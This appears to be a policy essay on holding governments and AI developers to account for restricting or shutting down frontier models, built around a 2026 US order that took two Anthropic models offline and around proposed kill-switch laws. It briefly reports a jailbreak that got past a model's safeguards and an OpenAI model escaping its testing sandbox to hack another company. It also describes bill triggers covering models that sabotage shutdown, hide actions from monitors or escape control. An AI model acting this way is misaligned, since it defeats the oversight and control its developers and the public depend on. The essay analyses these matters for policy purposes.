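# Holding governments and developers to account for shutting down or restricting frontier AI

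## What these powers are and what it means to be accountable for them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and sell access to them. In 2026 the United States government ordered one developer to cut off access to two frontier models and asked another to hold back a new one. Developers have also restricted their own models voluntarily. A government or developer that restricts a model is accountable if it has to explain the decision to someone who can judge it and do something about it.

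Lawmakers have no direct measure of capability, so they mostly define frontier models by the resources used to make them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, found that US bills often combine a high threshold for training computation with a threshold for cost or revenue. The European Union sets lower thresholds and can also designate smaller models directly, so its rules can cover models that American rules don't.

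### Why some models can be switched off

The working part of a model is its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. A hosted model's weights stay on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company. A user types into an app, or a customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the servers do the computing and send back only the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through app and API access, to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers.

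Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the host controls, so the host can refuse it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can also monitor use, limit its rate, revoke a customer's access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses these controls over that copy. The new holder can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help trace a copy to its source, but tracing a copy does not stop its use, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds these markers harder to sustain in downloadable models. The same paper says a released open-weight model is impossible to retract.

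A government can still order a company to stop hosting an open-weight model or to take down the download page, but it cannot remove the copies people have already made. A shutdown order can therefore fully work only on a hosted model whose weights have been neither released nor leaked.

### An order, a request, a company's choice

The clearest form of this power is a formal government order. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described as necessary to ensure compliance.

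An informal request is official pressure without a legal order. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source, described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the request. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, announced a limited preview "at their request" and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. After government testing and further meetings, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July.

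It is unclear how voluntary this was. A White House official told Axios that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. Axios' source also said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. But the same source said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had sent Anthropic its directive twelve days earlier, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. A company in that position may reasonably doubt that it is free to refuse. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, argues that a government can also command what a company offers voluntarily.

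Developers also restrict models without prompting from officials. In April 2026, Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity capabilities, with select partners instead of the public. The Information recounted this when OpenAI held a similar limited preview. RUSI traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to assess it.

A single case can involve more than one of these forms. The June directive named foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access because of how Anthropic complied. Anyone reviewing that outage has two decisions to examine, the government's and the company's.

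### From throttling to shutdown

Shutting a model down is the most drastic of many options. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper that proposes emergency plans for AI developers, sorts the measures the operator of a hosted model can take into five groups.

| Measure | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Frequency limits (throttling) | Caps the number of prompts, calls, users or connected applications |
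| User limits | Blocks particular people or groups, or serves only an approved list |
| Capability limits | Filters outputs, shortens the text a model can handle at once, or withdraws customers' ability to retrain it |
| Use limits | Bans high-stakes applications, or stops the model from browsing the web and operating other software |
| Shutdown | Pulls the model from the market, cuts power to its servers, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review approves |

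Operators can combine these measures. In one hypothetical scenario from the paper, a company finds that people are using its model for a destabilisation campaign and to steal trade secrets. It brings back a cap on prompts per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts the cap months later, once it has identified the culprits. Because operators have a range of options, the obvious question for a reviewer of any shutdown is whether a milder measure would have contained the danger.

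The question matters because a shutdown hurts people who did nothing wrong. It can break the products that customers have built on the model, and in some industries, according to *Deployment Corrections*, it could lead to deaths. Two early withdrawals were less disruptive because little depended on the models yet: Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days when the directive arrived, but Anthropic put its reach at hundreds of millions of people.

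### Why governments want the power, and two ways it fails

The argument for an emergency stop is that a failure already under way may become a catastrophe before anyone can deliberate. Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts all have one for this reason, and *Deployment Corrections* suggests that some restrictions on AI models should likewise trigger automatically. In 2026 officials worried most about hacking. CSIS links the White House's brief interest in government review before release to Mythos's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. In July OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that within days two members of Congress had a bill ready that would let the Department of Homeland Security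 order a model slowed or shut down. An attack of that kind could easily be over before a hearing with notice, evidence and argument was finished.

The comparison with reactors is limited, because a reactor shuts down automatically when an instrument reading passes a set level, and no such instrument exists for a language model. People often dispute whether a model has become too dangerous, which gives whoever can shut it down room to misuse that power. In June, Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and maintained that other public models could do what the jailbreak had produced.

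*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) offers a general standard for misuse. In the tradition that treats power as delegated, someone abuses power by exceeding the authority of an office or acting against the purposes for which the office exists. By this standard, misusing emergency powers over AI means using them for a purpose other than the stated one, more broadly or for longer than the danger requires, or against a chosen target for reasons unrelated to the danger.

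These kinds of misuse call for different evidence. An outsider who knows what the danger was can compare it with the breadth and length of a restriction. A hidden purpose or a grudge is harder to show, since that usually takes internal documents or a pattern of unequal treatment. A dispute from earlier in 2026 suggests what targeting can look like, though it did not involve a shutdown. The Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement statute historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to the trade site TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* Companies can have mixed motives too. RUSI notes that some observers saw the restricted release of Mythos as a publicity stunt.

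An honest mistake is not misuse under this definition, but it still calls for review. Grant and Keohane include unwise or unjust decisions, as well as unauthorised ones, among those that accountability exists to expose.

The power can also fail if nobody uses it when the danger is real. Developers have commercial reasons to hesitate because customers depend on the model and a less cautious competitor may gain ground. Officials may also hesitate if they fear a lawsuit or bad press. Legislators have been wary of the subject too. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut models down. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Anthropic objected to the June directive, but it still wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent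 statutory process.

Ryoji Morii, a company founder, told TechRound that overly concentrated authority invites abuse, while overly diffuse authority is useless when it is needed. Checks can make the second problem worse. If officials face an inquiry every time they use the power but never when they fail to use it, they will learn not to use it. The definition of accountability that Grant and Keohane quote covers this, since it requires the powerful to answer for inaction as well as action.

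### The four steps of accountability

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability in a way that can be tested. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, since people often use the word loosely to mean good government.

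Bovens treats informing the forum as part of the actor's duty. With emergency powers it is safer to count this separately, because an official who misuses a power has every reason to keep quiet about it. That gives four steps:

1. Someone outside learns of the act.
2. The decision-maker has to give reasons.
3. Someone else judges those reasons.
4. A consequence or a correction follows.

Making information public is only the first step toward accountability. Bovens insists that transparency is not the same as accountability, because no one in particular has to examine what is published. Whoever made the decision must be obliged to give reasons to a specific forum, so a voluntary press release does not meet the test.

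Grant and Keohane hold that accountability requires standards that both sides recognise as legitimate. In AI, these standards are often missing or secret. For example, the executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which the government previews powerful models before anyone else. A classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying the threshold evenly. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to models under published law.

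Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. They can be informal, such as damage to a reputation, and they can come from a different body than the one that exposed the failing, as when an ombudsman reports a problem and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. For people who have lost a model they rely on, the most important consequence is probably a correction that restores their access.

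The GPT-5.6 episode shows how early the sequence can fail. The public learned of the restriction within days, through press reports and OpenAI's own announcement. OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government, but when the restriction ended, a White House official denied in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had cleared anything: "No such permission is required or granted." If no official made a decision, none has to give reasons for it, and a court or committee has nothing to judge. The directive to Anthropic was harsher, but it is easier to hold someone to account for it because it came in a letter with a sender and a date. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which is a failure at the second step. When a developer restricts its own model, even the duty to explain may be absent. RUSI asks who sets the tiers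 of access in such arrangements, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

### Control before an order and review after it

Accountability in this sense always comes after the act. Grant and Keohane distinguish it from checks and balances, which prevent abuses by requiring institutions with different interests to agree before anyone can act. In the US Constitution, the president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability because it deals with what an official has already done. For AI models, a check might require a judge to sign an order or a second agency to agree to it. Accountability would mean that a court, legislature or inquiry examines an order already in force.

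Emergencies favour the second arrangement, because getting consent first uses up the time that the power exists to save. Anthropic logged the June directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access. Evidence is also thinnest in the first hours, and some of it may be secret. According to RUSI, there is also a political effect, because once officials describe an issue as an existential threat, fewer people make the decision and the usual expectations of debate and disclosure weaken. There is still a respectable argument for acting first, since a host can switch a model back on but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. However, customers do not get back the days they lost, and a short restriction may end before a review begins. OpenAI's limited preview, for example, was due to last thirteen days.

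People can keep some control over decisions made in an emergency if they debate the rules beforehand. *Deployment Corrections* describes restrictions that take effect automatically at thresholds fixed in advance, so the criteria are settled while there is still time to debate them. It also describes a moratorium under which a withdrawn model returns only after independent review. The operator can still act at once, but it no longer decides alone when the restriction ends. This guards against a premature return but doesn't help users if the reviewer is slow.

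Later review can also influence the original decision. Grant and Keohane observe that officials who anticipate a sanction may refrain from abuse. This works only if the officials believe that someone will find out about the abuse.

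## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out government licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two of its models.

Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary preview scheme. Under the scheme, developers could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

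That wording is narrower than a ban. Officials cannot cite section 3 as their authority to license models, but section 5 preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws, including Commerce's licensing power under export control law. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests, so only those filters kept the public from abilities that Anthropic ranked above those of any other model and nearly all human experts.

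Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which draws on unnamed sources from both sides, reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

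The 90-minute deadline that press reports often mention came from an informal demand, and Anthropic let it pass. The legal order arrived in a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly four and a half hours later.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text Bloomberg (2026) quoted. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. The letter did not itself order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

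In principle, Anthropic could have kept some Americans connected by serving only customers whose status it had confirmed. But it would have breached the order if even one foreign engineer had used an American company's account, and the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties and had no grace period, its decision to cut off everyone is hard to fault for the first few days. The case for a narrower arrangement grew stronger as the outage went on, though by then any such arrangement needed the government's agreement.

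### How the models came back

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique and says it does so in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list held more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time"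 and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. The export controls lasted 18 days, and Fable was unavailable to the public for about 19. Reports of a two-week standoff are accurate only for the outage experienced by approved users of Mythos 5, and "nearly 20 days" slightly overstates the Fable outage.

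Lutnick's second letter also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic set out its commitments, which have no stated end date, when the controls ended after 18 days. It will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and its engineers will work alongside the testers. It will also tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this extends nearly two years of joint testing. It is unclear whether the new parts were a condition of getting the models back, but Anthropic was in a poor position to bargain.

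### The legal tool

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive items abroad. The detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover physical goods, software and "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Under these rules, someone can export technology without shipping anything.

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the rule. The rule is why an export order could apply to a foreign engineer working inside Anthropic.

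Commerce usually adds items to its control lists by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, effective immediately. Officials have used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The June letter was much broader because it covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), described controlling both AI models and the provision of access to them as unprecedented.

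Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The first is a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, which fits badly with an order that also covered everyone else. The second is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. Members of Congress asked in a letter whether the act required agencies to consult each other first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of Commerce's export bureau later testified that no consultation had taken place and none was necessary.

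The weakest step in the legal argument is treating access to a hosted model as an "export", because users receive the model's answers but never its weights. The Harvard essay points out that Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It adds that the department decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a "release", because such access does not reveal the technology.

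Commerce could reply that access to a model can leak part of the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of using it. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make object code a deemed export, distillation should not make model access one.

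Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more generous to the government. A model's output might itself count as controlled technology if, for instance, it helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks. But this theory supports control of dangerous outputs, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the dangerous outputs. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. He still finds the legal basis plausible on its face. A customer who sued on 23 June argued the opposite.

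### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's side on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Rozenshtein quotes him calling the result of this jailbreak the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reported Sacks's claim that the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

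In his letter, Lutnick emphasized a different risk, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could also use a jailbreak. But according to the Harvard essay, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Anthropic maintained that the danger was small. On 12 June it described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. In a fuller account on 30 June, it acknowledged that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit code, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those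 results are right, attackers could still get everything in Amazon's report from other models after Fable went offline.

One of the parties ran these tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. They don't show how far a determined attacker could have taken the method, although Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

Anthropic had some outside support. The company asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, to review Amazon's report. She told Axios that the officials' reaction was "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that she considered the behaviour essential for people who defend software, and thought nobody could meaningfully fix it without weakening the model for them. If Anthropic's later figures are accurate, she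 was partly right, because the new filter stopped the technique but also blocks more of defenders' legitimate requests. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

Several facts that could settle the dispute are missing. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told officials, and it is unclear why it was testing Fable or when it first warned Anthropic. Press reports have not identified the other companies that called the government. The two sides also disagree about what happened before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, while another source told Axios only that officials had raised no objection. Each version is hard to reconcile with Sacks's picture of a reckless company,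 but both come from Anthropic's side.

### Justified, or retaliation?

The order looks most defensible given what officials knew on Friday morning. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. A version of it had just reached the public, and a company that had invested in Anthropic was reporting a flaw in the safeguards. Other companies were calling too. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily and used their legal powers only after that failed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. The controls also ended soon after Anthropic produced a fix, as one would expect if the flaw was the real concern.

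None of that explains why the order was so broad. If the worry was hostile intelligence services, the order could have named their countries. Commerce could fairly answer that Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries, so a narrower order would have added little, and that spies can pose as customers from elsewhere. But spies can also pose as Americans, whom the order did not restrict, so nationality was a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones.

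Those who suspect retaliation point out that the Pentagon had tried to blacklist Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the government imposed the export controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events were proving the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" given that the same administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

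Kahn reports that an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", may have inflamed tensions and helped bring on the controls. An expert's politics have no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. If Moussouris's politics influenced the decision, the order was at least partly a misuse of power, however serious the flaw.

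But one source's speculation doesn't prove the motive, and Hegseth's post shows only that he was pleased. An administration official told Axios that other models had not passed the bar set by Mythos. Two weeks later the government also restricted an OpenAI model, which makes it harder to argue that officials cared only about punishing Anthropic. They treated OpenAI more gently, but it had agreed to their requests before its model went public. The public evidence gives stronger grounds for criticising the June order's breadth than its motive.

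### OpenAI's preview and the unpublished framework

OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, with about 20 partners, on the day that Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos. OpenAI said publicly that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. Such approval looks more like a requirement to get permission than a requirement to inform the government.

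The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, did the testing. A source told Axios that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions until the public release. The centre had also tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

Both companies were by then waiting for the framework that the executive order had promised by 1 August. A White House official announced that it was complete by the deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went through it in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. They did not let anyone scan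 or photograph the document, so the companies have had to work largely from memory, sources told Axios.

The public knows about the framework from people who were briefed on it. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open ones, Axios reported, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It also has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by an unreleased model. That gap stood out because OpenAI had just confirmed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the hacking tests classified may be justified, since publishing them would show developers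 and attackers what officials can measure. The case for withholding the procedure, the deadlines and the definition of a covered model seems weaker.

### Is this licensing by another name?

A person familiar with the June order told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and predicted that companies would no longer dare to cross the White House. The administration rejects that description. It denied clearing GPT-5.6 and called the testing voluntary.

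Anthropic faced an actual licensing requirement between 12 and 30 June. In his first letter, Lutnick demanded a licence application and threatened prosecution. In his second, he listed who could have Mythos without a licence. The executive order's disclaimer did not prevent this, because Commerce was using a different power.

De facto licensing is a fair description of how the most capable closed models were treated in June and July, but the label needs more care with OpenAI. Nobody has produced an order or an explicit threat, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI contrasted its voluntary arrangement with Anthropic's situation. But while OpenAI was deciding how to answer, its main competitor's best public model was still offline because Anthropic had refused a similar request. An administration official had also told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to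 go through the administration, which is hard to reconcile with the later claim that companies need no permission.

The government seems to have treated Google more leniently in July. Google gave it access to the 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini reports no similar limit on Google's customers. One case isn't enough to tell whether the pressure had eased or officials considered that model less dangerous.

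An ordinary licensing system tells applicants what standard they must meet, how long a decision will take and how to challenge a refusal. In the summer of 2026, companies had to infer all of this from conversations with officials, so the word "licensing" makes the process sound more formal than it was. When Amazon wanted to warn officials about Fable, it went to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He already knew the Mythos rollout well because large banks planned to use the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

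The framework could have supplied the missing rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it by 10 September. The administration took another voluntary step later that month, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met Trump and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that promises independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted the commitment as a decision to stay with self-regulation. It binds the companies morally and does not prevent the Commerce Department from sending another letter.

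## Writing the power so that its use can be judged

Congress has never passed a law for shutting down an AI model, so in June the Commerce Department used one meant for exports. Anyone who wants to judge that decision must first argue about whether the law applied. A statute written for the purpose could settle that argument in advance. It could specify the danger that justifies using the power, the official who decides, the reasons that official must give and the day the order ends. A later reviewer could then compare the decision with the text. Most of these limits would slow the response to a real emergency, because the official would have to consult colleagues and write reasons.

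Drafters have weighed that trade-off differently in five texts. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill, H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

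In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a "last-resort" shutdown power in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Eleven MPs supported it but the government had not endorsed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. It came before the Commons on 16 June, four days after the order to Anthropic, as one of many new clauses listed in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

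California's text is a set of recommendations from an expert panel, which the Governor announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). There is no bill yet, but legislators can introduce one from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported.

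Only the European Union has a power in force. Article 93 of its AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the June order.

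The fifth text is *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), by Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation. Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency that would review an alleged danger within 72 hours and publish its findings within 30 days.

| | US House bill | UK clause NC12 | California report | EU AI Act, Article 93 | 72-hour review |
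|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, early December 2026 | Introduced, not law | Backbench proposal | Recommendation, no bill yet | In force | Essay, no bill |
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | Reasonable belief that AI contributed to a network compromise posing catastrophic risk | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | A credible, acute threat |
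| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Secretary of State | The state | European Commission | New independent agency |
| Reasons | Report to Congress, no deadline | Report to Parliament within seven days | Not specified | Exact grounds, given to the company | Written determination within 30 days |
| Milder steps | Action must be proportionate | None listed | Not specified | Mitigation, binding commitments | Four levels of remedy |
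| End date | None | None | Not specified | None | Lapses if officials miss a deadline |
| Effect during a challenge | Stays in force during a petition to the Secretary | Not specified | Not specified | Stays in force unless a court suspends it | Not specified |

### What must happen before officials can act

The US bill allows an order only once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident has occurred". Four kinds of event count. In the first, a model or somebody else sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down. In the second, the model does something its developer or operator did not intend that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. In the third, the model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system. In the fourth, the model escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that neither developer nor operator intended. Events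 during structured testing do not count, including those during "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

If the power can be used only after a specified incident, a reviewer can check the logs to see whether the incident happened. Officials also can't justify using the power with a forecast that nobody can check. The drawback is that the government may have to wait until the harm it wanted to prevent has happened.

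What happened in June probably does not meet this test. Nobody has reported deaths, large losses or a model acting on a purpose of its own. The jailbroken model did what its users asked, which is not one of the failures the bill lists. A lawyer might cite the bill's example of a model behaving against its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", but the bill gives that as an example of a model pursuing an unintended goal, and a jailbroken model is pursuing its user's goal. If Amazon's researchers were doing structured testing, the exclusion also applies.

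This matters because the bill's sponsors have presented it as a response to what happened in June. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) mentions the Anthropic shutdown and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". One supporter quoted there believes the bill lets the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. That phrase appears in the part of the bill on the controls companies must be able to apply, but the part on emergency orders requires an incident.

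Even the Hugging Face attack might not be covered, because it began inside a test. Lieu's office described the OpenAI model as escaping its testing sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken into another company is plainly no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company fighting an order could argue that the attack falls under that term. Congress could fix this by excluding only events that stay inside the test.

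The trigger is also too wide because it covers concealment and loss of control even when they cause no harm. If a coding agent hides a failed step from monitoring software during an ordinary job, it has concealed an "action", and the Secretary may issue an order affecting everyone who uses that model. Only the requirement that the response be proportionate could prevent such an order.

Sobel's clause handles human misuse better. A minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a compromise of a protected network, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means", and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. If criminals had used Amazon's jailbreak to disable hospital computers, a British minister could have acted, while an American official would have had to argue about the model's goals. The jailbreak report alone would not have been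 enough in Britain either, because nobody had yet used the jailbreak to compromise a network.

Other drafters let officials act on a risk, and Article 93 of the EU AI Act goes furthest. The Commission may demand measures to reduce a danger when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The article sets no test for restricting or withdrawing a model beyond "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires proportionality in any case, but the article as written sets a looser condition for the harsher measure. If the power had been enforceable in June, a credible jailbreak report might well have been enough to justify using it.

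*The FRONTIER Act*, a rival House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets a numerical standard. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model "will materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This threshold is less precise than it looks because it applies to a prediction. Two competent evaluators could look at the same jailbreak and disagree about whether it might contribute to that many deaths or serious injuries.

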